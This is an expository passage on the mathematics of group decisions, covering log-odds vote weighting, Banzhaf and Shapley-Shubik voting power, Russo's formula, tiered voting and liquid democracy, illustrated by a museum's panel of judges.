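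Shapley and Grofman expected simple majority rule to come close to the best rule in large groups. How close depends on how much the judges differ in competence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, compares upper bounds on the error of simple majority and log-odds weighting when the judges' competence is not far above one half. Each bound has the form e^(−E), and log-odds weighting raises E by about 2K times the variance of the judges' competence, where K is the number of judges. If all the judges are equally competent, the variance is zero and weighting has no advantage.

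For a group of 40 in which half the members have a 0.55 probability of being right and half have 0.65, E is 0.8 with equal votes and about 1.0 with log-odds weights. Using these weights helps about as much as adding ten judges with the same mix of abilities. A normal approximation puts the group's accuracy at about 90% with equal votes and 93% with log-odds weights. This gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the gain from correctly weighting one outstanding expert in a small group.

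### Fixed weights and changing influence

A judge's best weight depends only on that judge's own competence, not on how many other judges there are or how good they are. Shapley and Grofman call this counterintuitive, but it follows from the derivation because the weight measures how strongly a vote points to one option, and an independent colleague's presence does not change that. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes this as a useful property. An organisation whose voters come and go could give each one a weight once and revise it only if that voter's competence changed.

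A judge's voting power is their influence on the group's decision. Unlike the judge's weight, it depends on the other judges. A judge with competence 0.7 always has a weight of 0.847. In a group with judges at 0.55 and 0.60, that judge decides everything. With judges at 0.65 and 0.60, all three have equal power, and with judges at 0.90 and 0.60, the judge at 0.7 has none.

A judge's influence can differ from their weight because a group's decisions depend only on which sets of judges can outvote the rest. In the group with two judges at 0.9 and three at 0.6, the log-odds weights are in a ratio of about 5.4 to 1. Giving each strong judge a weight of 3 and each weak judge a weight of 1 produces the same decisions, and so the same 92.7% accuracy. Shapley and Grofman list other weights that work equally well, including 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15. In that set, the second strong judge has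 hardly more weight than the weak ones, despite being as competent as the first.

The museum therefore does not need to know its judges' competences exactly. The best rule for this group of five is the same for any competence above about 0.65, as long as the two strong judges are equally good. An error in estimating the weights matters only if it changes which judges can outvote the others.

The number of different rules is finite for the same reason, although it grows very fast. OEIS's *A001532*, an entry in an online catalogue of integer sequences, lists 175,428 for nine judges and 52,980,624 for ten. (Berend and Sapir's figure of 172,958 for nine judges leaves out the 2,470 rules under which at least one judge has no influence.) The museum doesn't need to search through these rules, because log-odds weights always give the best one.

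### How wrong the best rule can be

The museum can calculate the best rule's error rate exactly by adding up the smaller probability from each pair of mirror-image voting patterns. Seven judges produce 64 pairs. With 41 judges who all differ in competence there are about a trillion, so a formula that bounds the error without listing them is useful.

Berend and Kontorovich base their limits on a quantity called the committee potential. Each judge contributes his or her edge multiplied by his or her log-odds weight, and the potential Φ is the total:

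Φ = Σ (pᵢ − ½) × ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The error rate of the best rule is provably at most e^(−Φ/2) and at least 3/(4[1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ)]), where Φ is the group's potential. A group with known competences therefore has a low error rate if and only if its potential is high. The expert contributes 0.879 to the potential, and each judge with competence 0.6 contributes 0.041.

For the expert and six judges at 0.6, the potential is 1.122 and the bounds put the error between 0.1% and 57.1%. The true error is 9.9%. These bounds are useful for proving what happens as groups grow, but they are too wide to help the museum much with planning. Later researchers improved them by using the product of the judges' values of 2√(p(1 − p)) instead of the potential. The bounds of Kontorovich and Avital put the same group's error between 7.9% and 26.5%.

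No formula based on the potential alone can give the exact error, because groups with nearly the same potential can have quite different error rates. A group of 21 judges at 0.6 has a potential of 0.85, only slightly below the expert's 0.88. Simple majority rule, the best rule for those 21, is wrong 17.4% of the time, while the expert is wrong 10% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich find the same contrast in two extreme cases. Their upper bound on the error declines at the right rate for large groups of equally good judges who are barely better than chance, and their lower bound does so for a single judge who is almost perfect.

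### Using the expert and the crowd together

Replacing one of the museum's 41 judges of accuracy 0.6 with the expert raises the group's accuracy from 90.3% to 92.0% if everyone still has one vote, and to 95.2% if votes have log-odds weights. With these weights, the expert's vote counts for about 5.4 ordinary votes, so the museum follows the expert unless at least 23 of the other 40 judges disagree. This happens in about 9% of cases, and the crowd is right in four out of five of them.

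Combining the expert's vote with the crowd's is more accurate than relying on either alone, because each is often right when the other is wrong. With ten judges at 0.6 added to the expert, the best rule is right 90.6% of the time, and with twenty it is right 92.3% of the time. When the museum knows its judges' competences and they vote independently, it should therefore ask as many judges as it can, including the expert, and weight their votes by log-odds. If the other judges are too few or too weak to outweigh the expert even when they all agree, this weighting lets the expert decide alone.

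## Voting power and its link to accuracy

A judge's weight affects a group's accuracy only when that judge is pivotal, meaning that their vote settles the outcome. Game theorists and political scientists developed measures of this influence, called voting power, for councils and parliaments, where there may be no correct answer. The same measures apply to accuracy, because when one judge becomes slightly more competent, the group's accuracy rises at a rate equal to the probability that this judge is pivotal.

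### Power is not weight

Suppose a council has three members with 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs more than half of the 100 votes. As with the weights of 5, 4 and 3, any two members can outvote the third, so the member with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others. If two votes move from the second member to the first, the weights become 51, 47 and 2, and the first member decides every proposal alone.

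Until 1973, in the Council of the European Economic Community, a predecessor of the European Union, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Kirsch, in *A Mathematical View on Voting and Power*, points out that Luxembourg had no power. The other five countries had even numbers of votes, so their votes for a proposal could total 10 or 12 but never 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

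Banzhaf power is the probability that a judge is pivotal when all the others vote by fair coin toss. In the council with 49, 49 and 2 votes, each member is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens half the time with coin tosses, so each has a Banzhaf power of 0.5. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, and Lindner and Machover (2004), in *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, credit him with the first definition of voting power of this kind. His work went largely unnoticed, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the same idea independently in 1965. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, found that others had also developed equivalent theories in fields from sociology to electrical engineering.

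A judge's Banzhaf power is the fraction of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways the other n − 1 judges can vote in which that judge is pivotal. In the group of five with weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the other four judges can vote in 16 ways. A strong judge is pivotal in 8 of them and a weak judge in 4, so their Banzhaf powers are 0.5 and 0.25. A strong judge therefore has three times the weight of a weak one but only twice the power.

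The coin tosses make every combination of votes equally likely, so the result depends only on the voting rule. They are not meant to describe how judges behave.

### Shapley-Shubik power

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another measure. In this measure, the judges declare their support for an option one by one in a random order, and the judge whose weight first gives the supporters enough to win is pivotal. A judge's Shapley-Shubik power is the share of all possible orders in which that judge is pivotal. The group with weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 has 120 possible orders. Each strong judge is pivotal in 36 of them and each weak one in 16, so their powers are 0.3 and 0.133.

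Shapley-Shubik power has an equivalent definition in terms of competence. Suppose all the judges have the same competence, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A judge's Shapley-Shubik power is the probability of being pivotal, averaged over these values. Napel (2017) mentions this equivalence in *Voting Power* and refers to the mathematician Philip Straffin.

To see why it holds, suppose each judge draws a random number between 0 and 1 and the judges line up from the lowest number to the highest. Let the number of one chosen judge be the common competence. Every other judge votes correctly if his or her number is lower, which happens with probability equal to that competence. The other judges who vote correctly are then exactly those ahead of the chosen judge in the line, so the chosen judge is pivotal in the vote whenever he or she is pivotal in the line.

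When voters share the same unknown competence, their votes are also correlated, because one correct vote suggests that the competence is high and that the other votes are correct too. Ruff and Pukelsheim (2010) calculate a correlation of 1/3 between any two votes in *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules*.

Exactly one judge is pivotal in each order, so Shapley-Shubik powers always add up to 1. Ruff and Pukelsheim note that, as a result, five judges with equal votes each have a Shapley-Shubik power of 0.2 whether the group needs a simple majority or unanimity. Banzhaf power differs between these rules, at 0.375 for each judge under simple majority and 0.0625 under unanimity. The sum of the judges' Banzhaf powers, or total power, is 1.875 under simple majority and 0.3125 under unanimity. If the judges instead have weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, total power under simple majority is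 1.75.

### Why power is the rate at which accuracy rises

Each judge i in a group has competence pᵢ. Once everyone else has voted, either the outcome is already settled and judge i's competence makes no difference, or judge i is pivotal and the group is right exactly when judge i is right.

Let *a* be the probability that the other judges' correct votes are enough to win without this judge, and let πᵢ be the probability that this judge is pivotal. Because the judges are independent, the group's accuracy G is

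G = a + πᵢ × pᵢ

Both *a* and πᵢ depend only on the other judges and the voting rule, so the derivative of G with respect to pᵢ is πᵢ. Raising pᵢ by one percentage point therefore raises the group's accuracy by πᵢ percentage points.

Garban and Steif (2011) use this argument in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* to study how connected paths form through a random network. They credit the resulting formula to Grigory Margulis and Lucio Russo, who found it independently in 1974 and 1981.

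In the group of three whose weakest member improved while the others stayed at 0.60 and 0.70, each percentage point of improvement added a little under half a point to group accuracy once simple majority rule applied. The identity explains this, because under that rule the improving member is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46.

In the group with two judges at 0.9, three at 0.6 and weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, a strong judge is pivotal with probability 0.382 and a weak one with probability 0.086. If training could raise any one judge's competence by a point, the museum would gain more than four times as much by training a strong judge, although a strong judge may be harder to improve. (The same probabilities affect how much reason each judge has to make an effort.)

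These probabilities are lower than the judges' Banzhaf powers of 0.5 and 0.25, because competent judges agree more often than judges who vote at random, which makes close votes rarer. The two measures are equal when every other judge has a competence of one half, so Banzhaf power is the rate at which group accuracy rises as one judge improves while the others vote at random.

The argument needs a monotone rule, meaning that an extra vote for an option can never make that option lose. It also needs the judges to vote independently. If three judges all report the result of the same coin toss, no judge is ever pivotal under simple majority rule, because the other two always agree. But replacing the coin with one that is right more often raises the group's accuracy by the full amount of the improvement.

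### Adding up the judges

If all the judges have the same competence *p* and improve together, their effects on the group's accuracy add up. This gives Russo's formula:

dG/dp = π₁(p) + π₂(p) + … + πₙ(p)

When *p* is one half, the votes contain no information and the group is right half the time. For any higher competence, the group's accuracy is one half plus the total pivotal probability accumulated on the way from one half to *p*:

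G(p) = ½ + ∫ [π₁(t) + … + πₙ(t)] dt, for t from ½ to p

With five judges under simple majority rule, for example, each judge is pivotal when the other four split two to two, which happens with probability 6p²(1 − p)².

| Competence of each judge | Probability that a given judge is pivotal | Sum for all five judges | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.875 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.346 | 1.728 | 0.683 |
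| 0.7 | 0.265 | 1.323 | 0.837 |
| 0.8 | 0.154 | 0.768 | 0.942 |
| 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.243 | 0.991 |

As competence rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the sum of the judges' probabilities of being pivotal averages about 1.83. Multiplying this by the 0.1 increase in competence gives the rise in group accuracy, about 0.183. At a competence of 0.9, each judge is rarely pivotal because the other four rarely split evenly, and there is little accuracy left to gain.

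A judge who decides alone is always pivotal, so the sum is always 1 and accuracy rises exactly as fast as competence. The accuracy of the group of five rises faster than this until its members reach a competence of about 0.76. The group's lead over a single member is greatest at that point, with an accuracy of 90.7% against 76%. As competence rises further, the single judge catches up, and both are perfect when *p* reaches 1.

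Russo's formula gives another reason why Shapley-Shubik powers add up to 1. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the group goes from always wrong to always right, so the sum of the judges' pivotal probabilities, integrated over that range, must be 1. Voting rules differ only in how this total is spread over the range. For 41 judges under simple majority rule, the sum is 5.14 at a competence of 0.5, 2.27 at 0.6 and only 0.16 at 0.7, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few points of competence above one half.

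### Why simple majority rule has the most total power

For any odd number of judges, no rule gives the judges more total power than simple majority rule. The proof begins with a link between power and being on the winning side.

Suppose all the judges vote by tossing coins. A pivotal judge is always on the winning side, because the outcome follows that judge's vote. A judge who isn't pivotal is on the winning side half the time, because the other votes have settled the outcome and the judge's coin is independent of them. A judge with Banzhaf power B is therefore on the winning side with probability ½ + B/2, a result that Kirsch traces to Dubey and Shapley. The probability of being on the losing side is ½ − B/2, so the difference is B.

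Adding up these differences shows that total power equals the average number of judges on the winning side minus the average number on the losing side. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, uses this to complete the proof. For any given set of votes, the number of winners minus the number of losers is greatest when the larger camp wins. The larger camp always wins under simple majority rule, so no other rule can have higher total power.

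With weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the smaller camp wins in only two of the 32 possible voting patterns, when the two strong judges vote for one option and the three weak judges vote for the other. In those two patterns, the winners number one fewer than the losers, whereas under simple majority rule they would number one more. This lowers the average margin of winners over losers by 2 × 2/32, or 0.125, which is the difference between simple majority rule's total power of 1.875 and this rule's 1.75.

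Under simple majority rule, the judges' total voting power equals the average lead of the larger camp when each of *n* judges votes by coin toss. Each vote moves the lead up or down by one, so the typical lead grows with the square root of *n*. The normal approximation gives an average lead of about √(2n/π). For 41 judges this is 5.11, close to the exact value of 5.14. Dividing by 41 gives each judge a power of about 0.125. Quadrupling the number of judges roughly halves each judge's power, so the total roughly doubles.

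A judge who decides alone, whom mathematicians call a dictator, has a power of 1 and the others have none. The total of 1 is the lowest possible for a balanced rule, meaning one under which each option wins half the time when all the judges toss coins. Rules that favour one option can have a lower total, and Ruff and Pukelsheim show that unanimity has the lowest of all, n/2ⁿ⁻¹. For a jury of twelve that must be unanimous to convict, the total is about 0.006. If the jurors toss coins, a juror's vote rarely changes the verdict, because at least one of the other eleven almost always votes to acquit.

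### The most and least accurate rules for equal judges

If equally competent judges are better than chance, the rule with the most total power is also the most accurate, because the judges' log-odds weights are equal. Mossel (2020) proves in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* that simple majority rule is more accurate than any other rule if the number of such judges is odd and their competence is below 1.

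At the other end, Mossel proves that a dictator is the least accurate of all monotone, balanced rules for such judges. The proof relies on a lower limit for the total pivotal probability. For every rule of this kind, the total is at least

G(1 − G)/(p(1 − p))

and for any rule other than a dictator it is strictly greater. At a competence of one half, the limit is 1, so every other rule's accuracy starts to rise faster than a dictator's. To fall back to the dictator's level at some higher competence, the rule's accuracy would have to meet the line G = p from above, and at the meeting point it could not be rising faster than the line, whose slope is 1. But where G equals p, the limit is again 1, and the rule's accuracy must be rising faster than that. The two therefore cannot meet until everyone is perfect.

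With five judges at 0.6, a dictator is right 60% of the time. Weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 67.1% and simple majority rule gives 68.3%. (The dictator in this comparison is no better than the other judges, so the result does not apply to the museum's expert.)

Among equally competent judges, more total power means more accuracy when their competence is close to one half, because total power is the slope of the accuracy curve there. At higher competence, a rule with more total power can be less accurate. Suppose a museum has nine equally competent judges and considers two rules. Under the first, two senior judges decide whenever they agree, and otherwise the majority of the remaining seven decides, which gives a total power of 2.09. Under the second, a simple majority of five judges decides and the other four are ignored, which gives a total of 1.875. If the judges are competent enough,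 the second rule is more accurate despite its lower total power.

At a competence of 0.6, the rule with senior judges is right 70.1% of the time and the majority of five 68.3%. At 0.95, the majority of five is slightly more accurate, at 99.88% against 99.75%. Highly competent judges rarely err, so accuracy at that level depends mostly on how many of them must err together to produce a wrong decision. Two errors can be enough under the rule with senior judges, while a majority of five requires at least three.

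### An approximation for judges close to chance

Because Banzhaf power is the slope of the accuracy curve at one half, it gives a simple estimate of accuracy for judges who are only slightly better than chance. Each judge contributes his or her edge multiplied by his or her Banzhaf power Bᵢ:

G ≈ ½ + (p₁ − ½)B₁ + (p₂ − ½)B₂ + … + (pₙ − ½)Bₙ

For three judges under simple majority rule, it is easy to see what the approximation leaves out. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the judges' edges, O'Donnell's expansion of the rule as a polynomial leads to the exact accuracy:

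G = ½ + ½(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) − 2e₁e₂e₃

The approximation drops the last term. For three judges at 0.6, it gives 65%, which is 0.2 points above the true figure of 64.8%. For three judges at 0.9, it gives an impossible 110%, while the true figure is 97.2%. The exact formula has more terms for larger groups, but if the rule treats the two options alike, every term the approximation drops contains a product of at least three edges, so these terms are very small when the edges are small.

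The approximation works only if the judges' edges are well below 1/√n, because total power grows with √n. For 41 judges with an accuracy of 0.51 under simple majority rule, the approximation and the exact calculation both give a group accuracy of 55.1%. At 0.6, the approximation gives 101.4%, while the true accuracy is 90.3%. The approximation uses the slope at 0.5 throughout, but the true slope has fallen by more than half at 0.6.

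When the edges are that small, the approximation also works for judges of unequal competence. In the group with weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, suppose the two judges with weight 3 have a competence of 0.54 and the other three have 0.51. The first two add 2 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 4 percentage points, to the 50% baseline, and the other three add 3 × 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.75 points. The estimate is 54.75%, and the exact figure is 54.745%. If the two competence levels were swapped under the same voting rule, the total power would still be 1.75, but the estimate would drop to 54% because the judges with smaller edges would hold more of the power.

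## Whether spreading power evenly makes a group more accurate

For judges whose accuracy is close to chance, a group's advantage over a coin toss is roughly the sum of each judge's own advantage multiplied by his or her Banzhaf power. A voting rule can therefore make a group more accurate by giving the judges more power in total or by giving more of the power to the better judges. Simple majority rule gives the judges the most total power, but it gives good and bad judges equal power. The argument for preferring moderate judges to one expert is based only on total power.

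### The argument from Banzhaf power

Georgiou starts from the fact that a judge's pivotal probability is the rate at which group accuracy rises with that judge's competence. According to Georgiou, this rate is highest when everyone's competence is close to one half, so a vote matters most among moderate judges. High Banzhaf power goes with high group accuracy, and an equitable distribution of power, or "democracy", produces both. Georgiou infers that independent judges of moderate competence may be preferable to one excellent expert.

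Georgiou cites Berg for the link between power, accuracy and equality. The Berg results that Georgiou reports mostly compare voting rules for the same judges, such as a single large vote and a vote in teams. But the last step of the argument replaces an expert with different, weaker judges. Georgiou gives no source for that step, and it does not follow from a comparison of voting rules.

If all the judges have the same competence and use simple majority rule, the slope of the accuracy curve, and with it each judge's chance of being pivotal, does peak at a competence of one half. But the group is right only 50% of the time at that point, so a museum that hired judges to make their votes as pivotal as possible would end up with people who do no better than guessing. Five judges with a competence of 0.9 are each pivotal only about 5% of the time, yet their majority is right 99.1% of the time.

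If competences can differ, a judge can be pivotal more often than when everyone has a competence of one half. Suppose one of three judges is always right and another is always wrong. Their votes cancel, so the third judge is always pivotal and the group is exactly as accurate as that judge. When all three toss coins, each judge is pivotal half the time.

Replacing good judges with moderate ones doesn't change anyone's Banzhaf power, which depends only on the voting rule. Moderate judges are pivotal more often in real votes, but only because they make more mistakes and so disagree more.

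### Total power and who holds it

Georgiou's second step, from high power to high accuracy, works for equally competent judges who are close to chance. For unequal judges, it helps to split the approximation into two parts. If ē is the judges' average edge, then

G ≈ ½ + ē × (B₁ + … + Bₙ) + [(e₁ − ē)B₁ + … + (eₙ − ē)Bₙ]

The first term after the ½ is the average edge multiplied by total power. The term in square brackets is positive when the better judges have more power and zero when everyone has the same power. For a group with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average edge is 0.2.

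| Rule | Total power | Average edge × total power | Gain from giving better judges more power | Estimated accuracy | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority rule | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.792 |
| Expert rule | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Total voting power is 50% higher under simple majority rule than under the expert rule, but accuracy is 10.8 percentage points lower. The extra power belongs to the two weaker judges, who use it to outvote the expert.

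The log-odds weights that Shapley and Grofman recommend give more weight to more competent judges, and Georgiou's own paper later adopts them as the best way to combine classifiers. The paper also reports Berg's result on judges who sit on several teams and so have more than one vote. Their extra votes can make the group more accurate, but only if these judges are more competent than the rest by a certain margin.

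A simple vote without teams has a similar threshold. Suppose an odd number of judges vote, all with a competence of 0.6 except one, and the museum considers giving that judge three votes instead of one. The extra votes change the outcome only when the others oppose this judge by a margin of two votes. The museum should then side with this judge if the judge's odds of being right are greater than 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which corresponds to a competence of about 0.692. A judge at 0.65 is better than the others, but not by enough to justify three votes.

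Equal power doesn't guarantee high total power either. Suppose five judges, who are each right 60% of the time, choose the left-hand painting only if they all vote for it, and otherwise choose the right-hand one. The judges have equal power, but each has very little. The group is correct only 7.8% of the time when the left-hand painting is the original, and 99% of the time when the right-hand one is. The average is 53.4%, so the museum would do better to ask any one of the five.

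Georgiou also mentions that social scientists have for decades used Condorcet's theorem as proof that a jury performs better than a single judge. But the theorem compares the jury only with one of its own members, not with a more competent judge.

### What dispersed power does guarantee

A version of the claim about dispersed power is true for large groups. Kalai's *Social indeterminacy* (2004) extended Condorcet's theorem from simple majority rule to every monotone rule that treats the two options alike. The judges vote independently, each with the same probability *p* of being right. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 1 for every *p* above one half if and only if the largest Shapley-Shubik power of any judge approaches 0.

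If one judge has a lot of power, the group needs a wide range of competence to go from being right 5% of the time to being right 95% of the time. A judge's Shapley-Shubik power is their probability of being pivotal, averaged over all competences. Inside the range, that probability is at most 1, so this part of the average is at most the width of the range. Outside it, the group's accuracy changes by only 0.05 on each side, so all the judges' pivotal probabilities together add only 0.05 on each side. No judge's power can therefore exceed the width of the range plus 0.1. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) uses this argument in one of its proofs.

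If one judge has a Shapley-Shubik power of 0.5, the range of competence over which the group's accuracy rises from 5% to 95% must be at least 0.4 wide. The rule treats the options alike, so this range is centred on one half, and members' competence must be at least 0.7 for the group to be right 95% of the time. Adding more judges does not lower this minimum as long as the powerful judge keeps that power.

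The other direction, that small individual powers make the group accurate, is harder to prove. Kalai and Lifshitz show that if no judge's Shapley-Shubik power is greater than *t*, the width of the range is at most a constant divided by log(1/*t*). This improves on Kalai's original bound, which had log log(1/*t*) instead, but the new bound still shrinks very slowly. The largest power has to fall from 1/100 to 1/10,000 to halve it. Under simple majority rule with *n* judges, the actual width shrinks as 1/√*n*, so going from 100 judges to 10,000 makes it ten times narrower.

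No general guarantee can do much better, because some rules with perfectly equal power are that slow. Kalai and Lifshitz use a rule by Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial that divides the voters into "tribes" and adopts an option if at least one tribe votes for it unanimously. In a small version, 15 judges form five groups of three, and the museum chooses the left-hand painting if any group is unanimous for it and the right-hand one otherwise. If each judge has a competence of 0.6, this rule is right 71.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% under simple majority rule. Nine judges under simple majority rule would do better than these 15, although all 15 have equal power.

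### Why Banzhaf power is the wrong measure here

Kalai's theorem is about Shapley-Shubik power, and the equivalence fails for Banzhaf power. In an example from Kalai and Lifshitz with n voters, the majority wins if its lead is at least n^(2/3) votes, and otherwise one particular voter decides. With a million voters, the required lead is 10,000 votes. If every voter tosses a coin, the lead is typically around 1,000, so that one voter almost always decides and has a Banzhaf power of nearly 1.

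If the voters instead have a competence of 0.51, the correct option leads by about 20,000 votes on average, so the special voter hardly ever matters and the group is almost always right. The special voter's Shapley-Shubik power is only about 0.01, because that voter decides only if the common competence is between about 0.495 and 0.505. A group of barely competent members can therefore be close to infallible even when one person has nearly all the Banzhaf power.

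Small Banzhaf powers are enough to make a large group accurate if the rule doesn't strongly favour one option. Kalai and Lifshitz prove that, under such a rule, if every judge's Banzhaf power is small, every judge's Shapley-Shubik power is small too. But a large group can also be accurate without evenly spread Banzhaf power.

The theorem's requirement that the rule treat both options alike is also necessary. Lindner (2004), in *Power Measures in Large Weighted Voting Games*, studied votes in which many small voters need a fixed share of the votes to adopt a proposal. If their competence is 0.6 and the quota is 71%, roughly the quota the Council of the European Union used for decades, a large group almost never adopts a proposal, because only about 60% vote for it even when it is right. If half of all proposals are right, accuracy approaches 50%, even though each member's power approaches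 zero.

### An expert with a fixed share of the votes

Kalai's theorem assumes that every judge is equally competent, so it doesn't directly cover an expert among weaker colleagues. Lindner (2005), in *Preference Aggregation versus Truth-tracking*, comes closer to that case. A few large voters hold a fixed share of the votes, and many small voters divide the rest. As the number of small voters grows, their combined vote becomes more predictable. In the limit, the group is as accurate as the large voters would be alone, with the quota adjusted for the small voters' votes.

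Suppose the museum gives its expert 20% of the votes and divides the other 80% equally among thousands of judges who are each right 60% of the time. The correct painting gets about 60% of these judges' votes, which is 48% of the total, and the copy gets 32%. The expert's 20% therefore decides the result, and the group is right 90% of the time, as often as the expert, however many judges join. If the expert has only 10% of the votes, the other judges alone give the correct painting about 54% of the total, so the expert can no longer change the result. The group's accuracy then approaches 100% as more judges join.

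With log-odds weights, the expert has about 20% of the total weight when there are 22 colleagues, but only about 0.5% when there are a thousand. The expert's share should therefore shrink as the group grows. A fixed share that suits a small committee can prevent a large one from benefiting from its size.

Kalai's theorem describes only what happens as a group keeps growing, so it doesn't settle the choice for a group of ordinary size. If the museum has 21 judges who are each right with probability 0.6, simple majority rule gives each of them a Shapley-Shubik power of only 1/21, but their majority decision is still less accurate than the expert's.

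### Voting in tiers

Organisations often divide voters into groups, let each group decide by majority, and then take a majority of the groups' decisions. This can spread power as evenly as a direct vote, but it is less accurate than a direct vote when the judges are equally competent, independent and better than chance. Philip Boland proved this for two-tier voting in the 1980s, partly with Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong. Böttcher and Kernell extended the proof to any number of tiers in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021).

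Nine judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer 73.3% of the time in a single majority vote and 71.6% of the time in a tiered vote with three groups of three. The tiered vote also lowers each judge's Banzhaf power from 0.273 to 0.25. A judge in the tiered vote is pivotal only if the other two members of the group disagree and the other two groups also disagree. Each disagreement occurs half the time if every judge is equally likely to vote either way.

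The loss comes from votes that split five to four. If the four judges in the minority include two from each of two groups, they win both groups and therefore the vote. This is true of 27 of the 126 ways to choose four judges from nine. Sometimes the minority that wins this way is right, which adds 3.6 percentage points to the group's accuracy. More often it is wrong, which subtracts 5.4 points, so the direct vote is more accurate by 1.8 points.

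A rule that spreads power unevenly can be more accurate than one that spreads it evenly. When nine equal judges vote in three groups of three, each has the same power, and the total is 2.25. If they vote directly but two of them have two votes each, the total rises to 2.30. The group is then right 71.9% of the time, slightly more often than with the three groups, even though there is no good reason to favour those two judges. For equal judges near chance, total power predicts accuracy, and evenness matters only because the rule with the most total power happens to be even.

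Georgiou reports Boland's further finding that many small teams do better than a few large ones. This is correct, but Böttcher and Kernell prove that, in large electorates, two-tier voting is least accurate between these extremes, when the number of groups equals the number of voters in each. They illustrate the reason by counting the fewest votes that can win among 81 voters. The accuracies in the table are for judges who are each right with probability 0.6.

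| Arrangement of 81 judges | Fewest votes that can win | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One direct vote | 41 | 96.6% |
| 27 groups of 3 | 28 | 94.4% |
| 3 groups of 27 | 28 | 94.3% |
| 9 groups of 9 | 25 | 93.7% |

These losses are small enough that an organisation might accept them for convenience. Berg and Paroush (1998), in *Collective decision making in hierarchies*, treat the design of a hierarchy as a trade-off between accuracy and savings in time and money.

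The losses can be much larger if the judges' votes are not independent. In *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004) prove that for any rule that isn't a weighted majority rule, some pattern of correlated votes makes the group always wrong although each judge is right more than half the time. For example, suppose nine judges are split into three groups of three, each group decides by majority, and the majority of groups determines the final decision. In every case, all three members of one randomly chosen group are right, along with exactly one randomly chosen member of each of the other groups. Each judge is then right five times out of nine, but two of the three groups are always wrong, and so is the final decision. A direct vote among the nine judges would be right every time, by five to four.

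Voting in tiers can also make a group more accurate. In an example from Böttcher and Kernell, three people turn out to vote in each of two well-informed groups, and five turn out in a badly informed third group. If the well-informed voters are right 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, a direct vote is right 68.5% of the time. Voting by groups is right 94.5% of the time, because the third group casts only one of the three group votes, however many of its members turn out.

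A similar exception may apply to animals that move and feed in groups. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (Kao and Couzin, 2019) models groups whose members interact mainly with certain companions. Dividing a group in this way always loses information, because it effectively silences some members. Whether the group's decisions get worse depends on the kind of information its members receive.

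### Handing one's vote to someone better

In liquid democracy, which some political parties and online organisations have tried, each person can vote or delegate their vote to someone else, who then votes with the combined weight. If people delegate to more competent colleagues, better judges cast the delegated votes, but power becomes more concentrated.

Delegations that each look sensible can make a group much less accurate. Consider a group in which 40 judges are each right 60% of the time and one is right 70% of the time. If everyone votes, the majority is right 90.9% of the time. If the 40 all delegate to the best judge, accuracy drops to 70%. Twenty delegations are enough to cause this drop, because the best judge then has 21 of the 41 votes.

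*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018) studied vote delegation in networks where each voter can recognise neighbours who are clearly more competent. It proved that if voters decide whether to delegate using only this local information, no procedure can both improve accuracy in some networks and avoid serious harm to accuracy in all large ones. In the worst networks, too many votes reach the same person. A procedure that uses information about the whole network and caps the number of votes anyone can collect can do both.

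Such networks may be unusual. *In Defense of Liquid Democracy* (Daniel Halpern, Joseph Halpern and colleagues, 2021) models delegation as partly random and finds that it helps large groups under two conditions. The largest number of votes held by one person must grow more slowly than the group, and delegation must raise the average competence behind the votes by at least some fixed amount.

The first condition matters because it limits how much the correct option's share of the vote can vary. If no delegate has more than 1% of the votes, the standard deviation of that share is at most 5 percentage points, whatever the pattern of delegation. With an average competence of 0.6, the expected share is then at least two standard deviations above one half. If one delegate can have 25% of the votes, the limit on the standard deviation rises to 25 points, and an average competence of 0.6 no longer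 gives much protection against a wrong decision.

Small groups have little room for delegation, even when everybody knows who the expert is. Suppose a group has one member who is right 70% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time. If all five vote, the group is right 71.7% of the time. If one of the four delegates to the expert, accuracy rises slightly, to 72.0%. If a second makes the same reasonable choice, the expert has three of the five votes and decides alone, so accuracy falls to 70%, which is lower than if nobody had delegated.

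People who doubt their own judgement can also abstain. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models an election in which voters have information of varying quality and all want the same outcome. In equilibrium, some abstain in deference to better-informed voters. Abstaining spreads a person's influence across all the remaining voters, while delegating gives it to one of them. In the group of 41, if 20 of the judges with accuracy 0.6 abstain, the others are right 83.7% of the time. That is worse than if everyone votes, but far better than the 70% if the same 20 delegate to the best judge.

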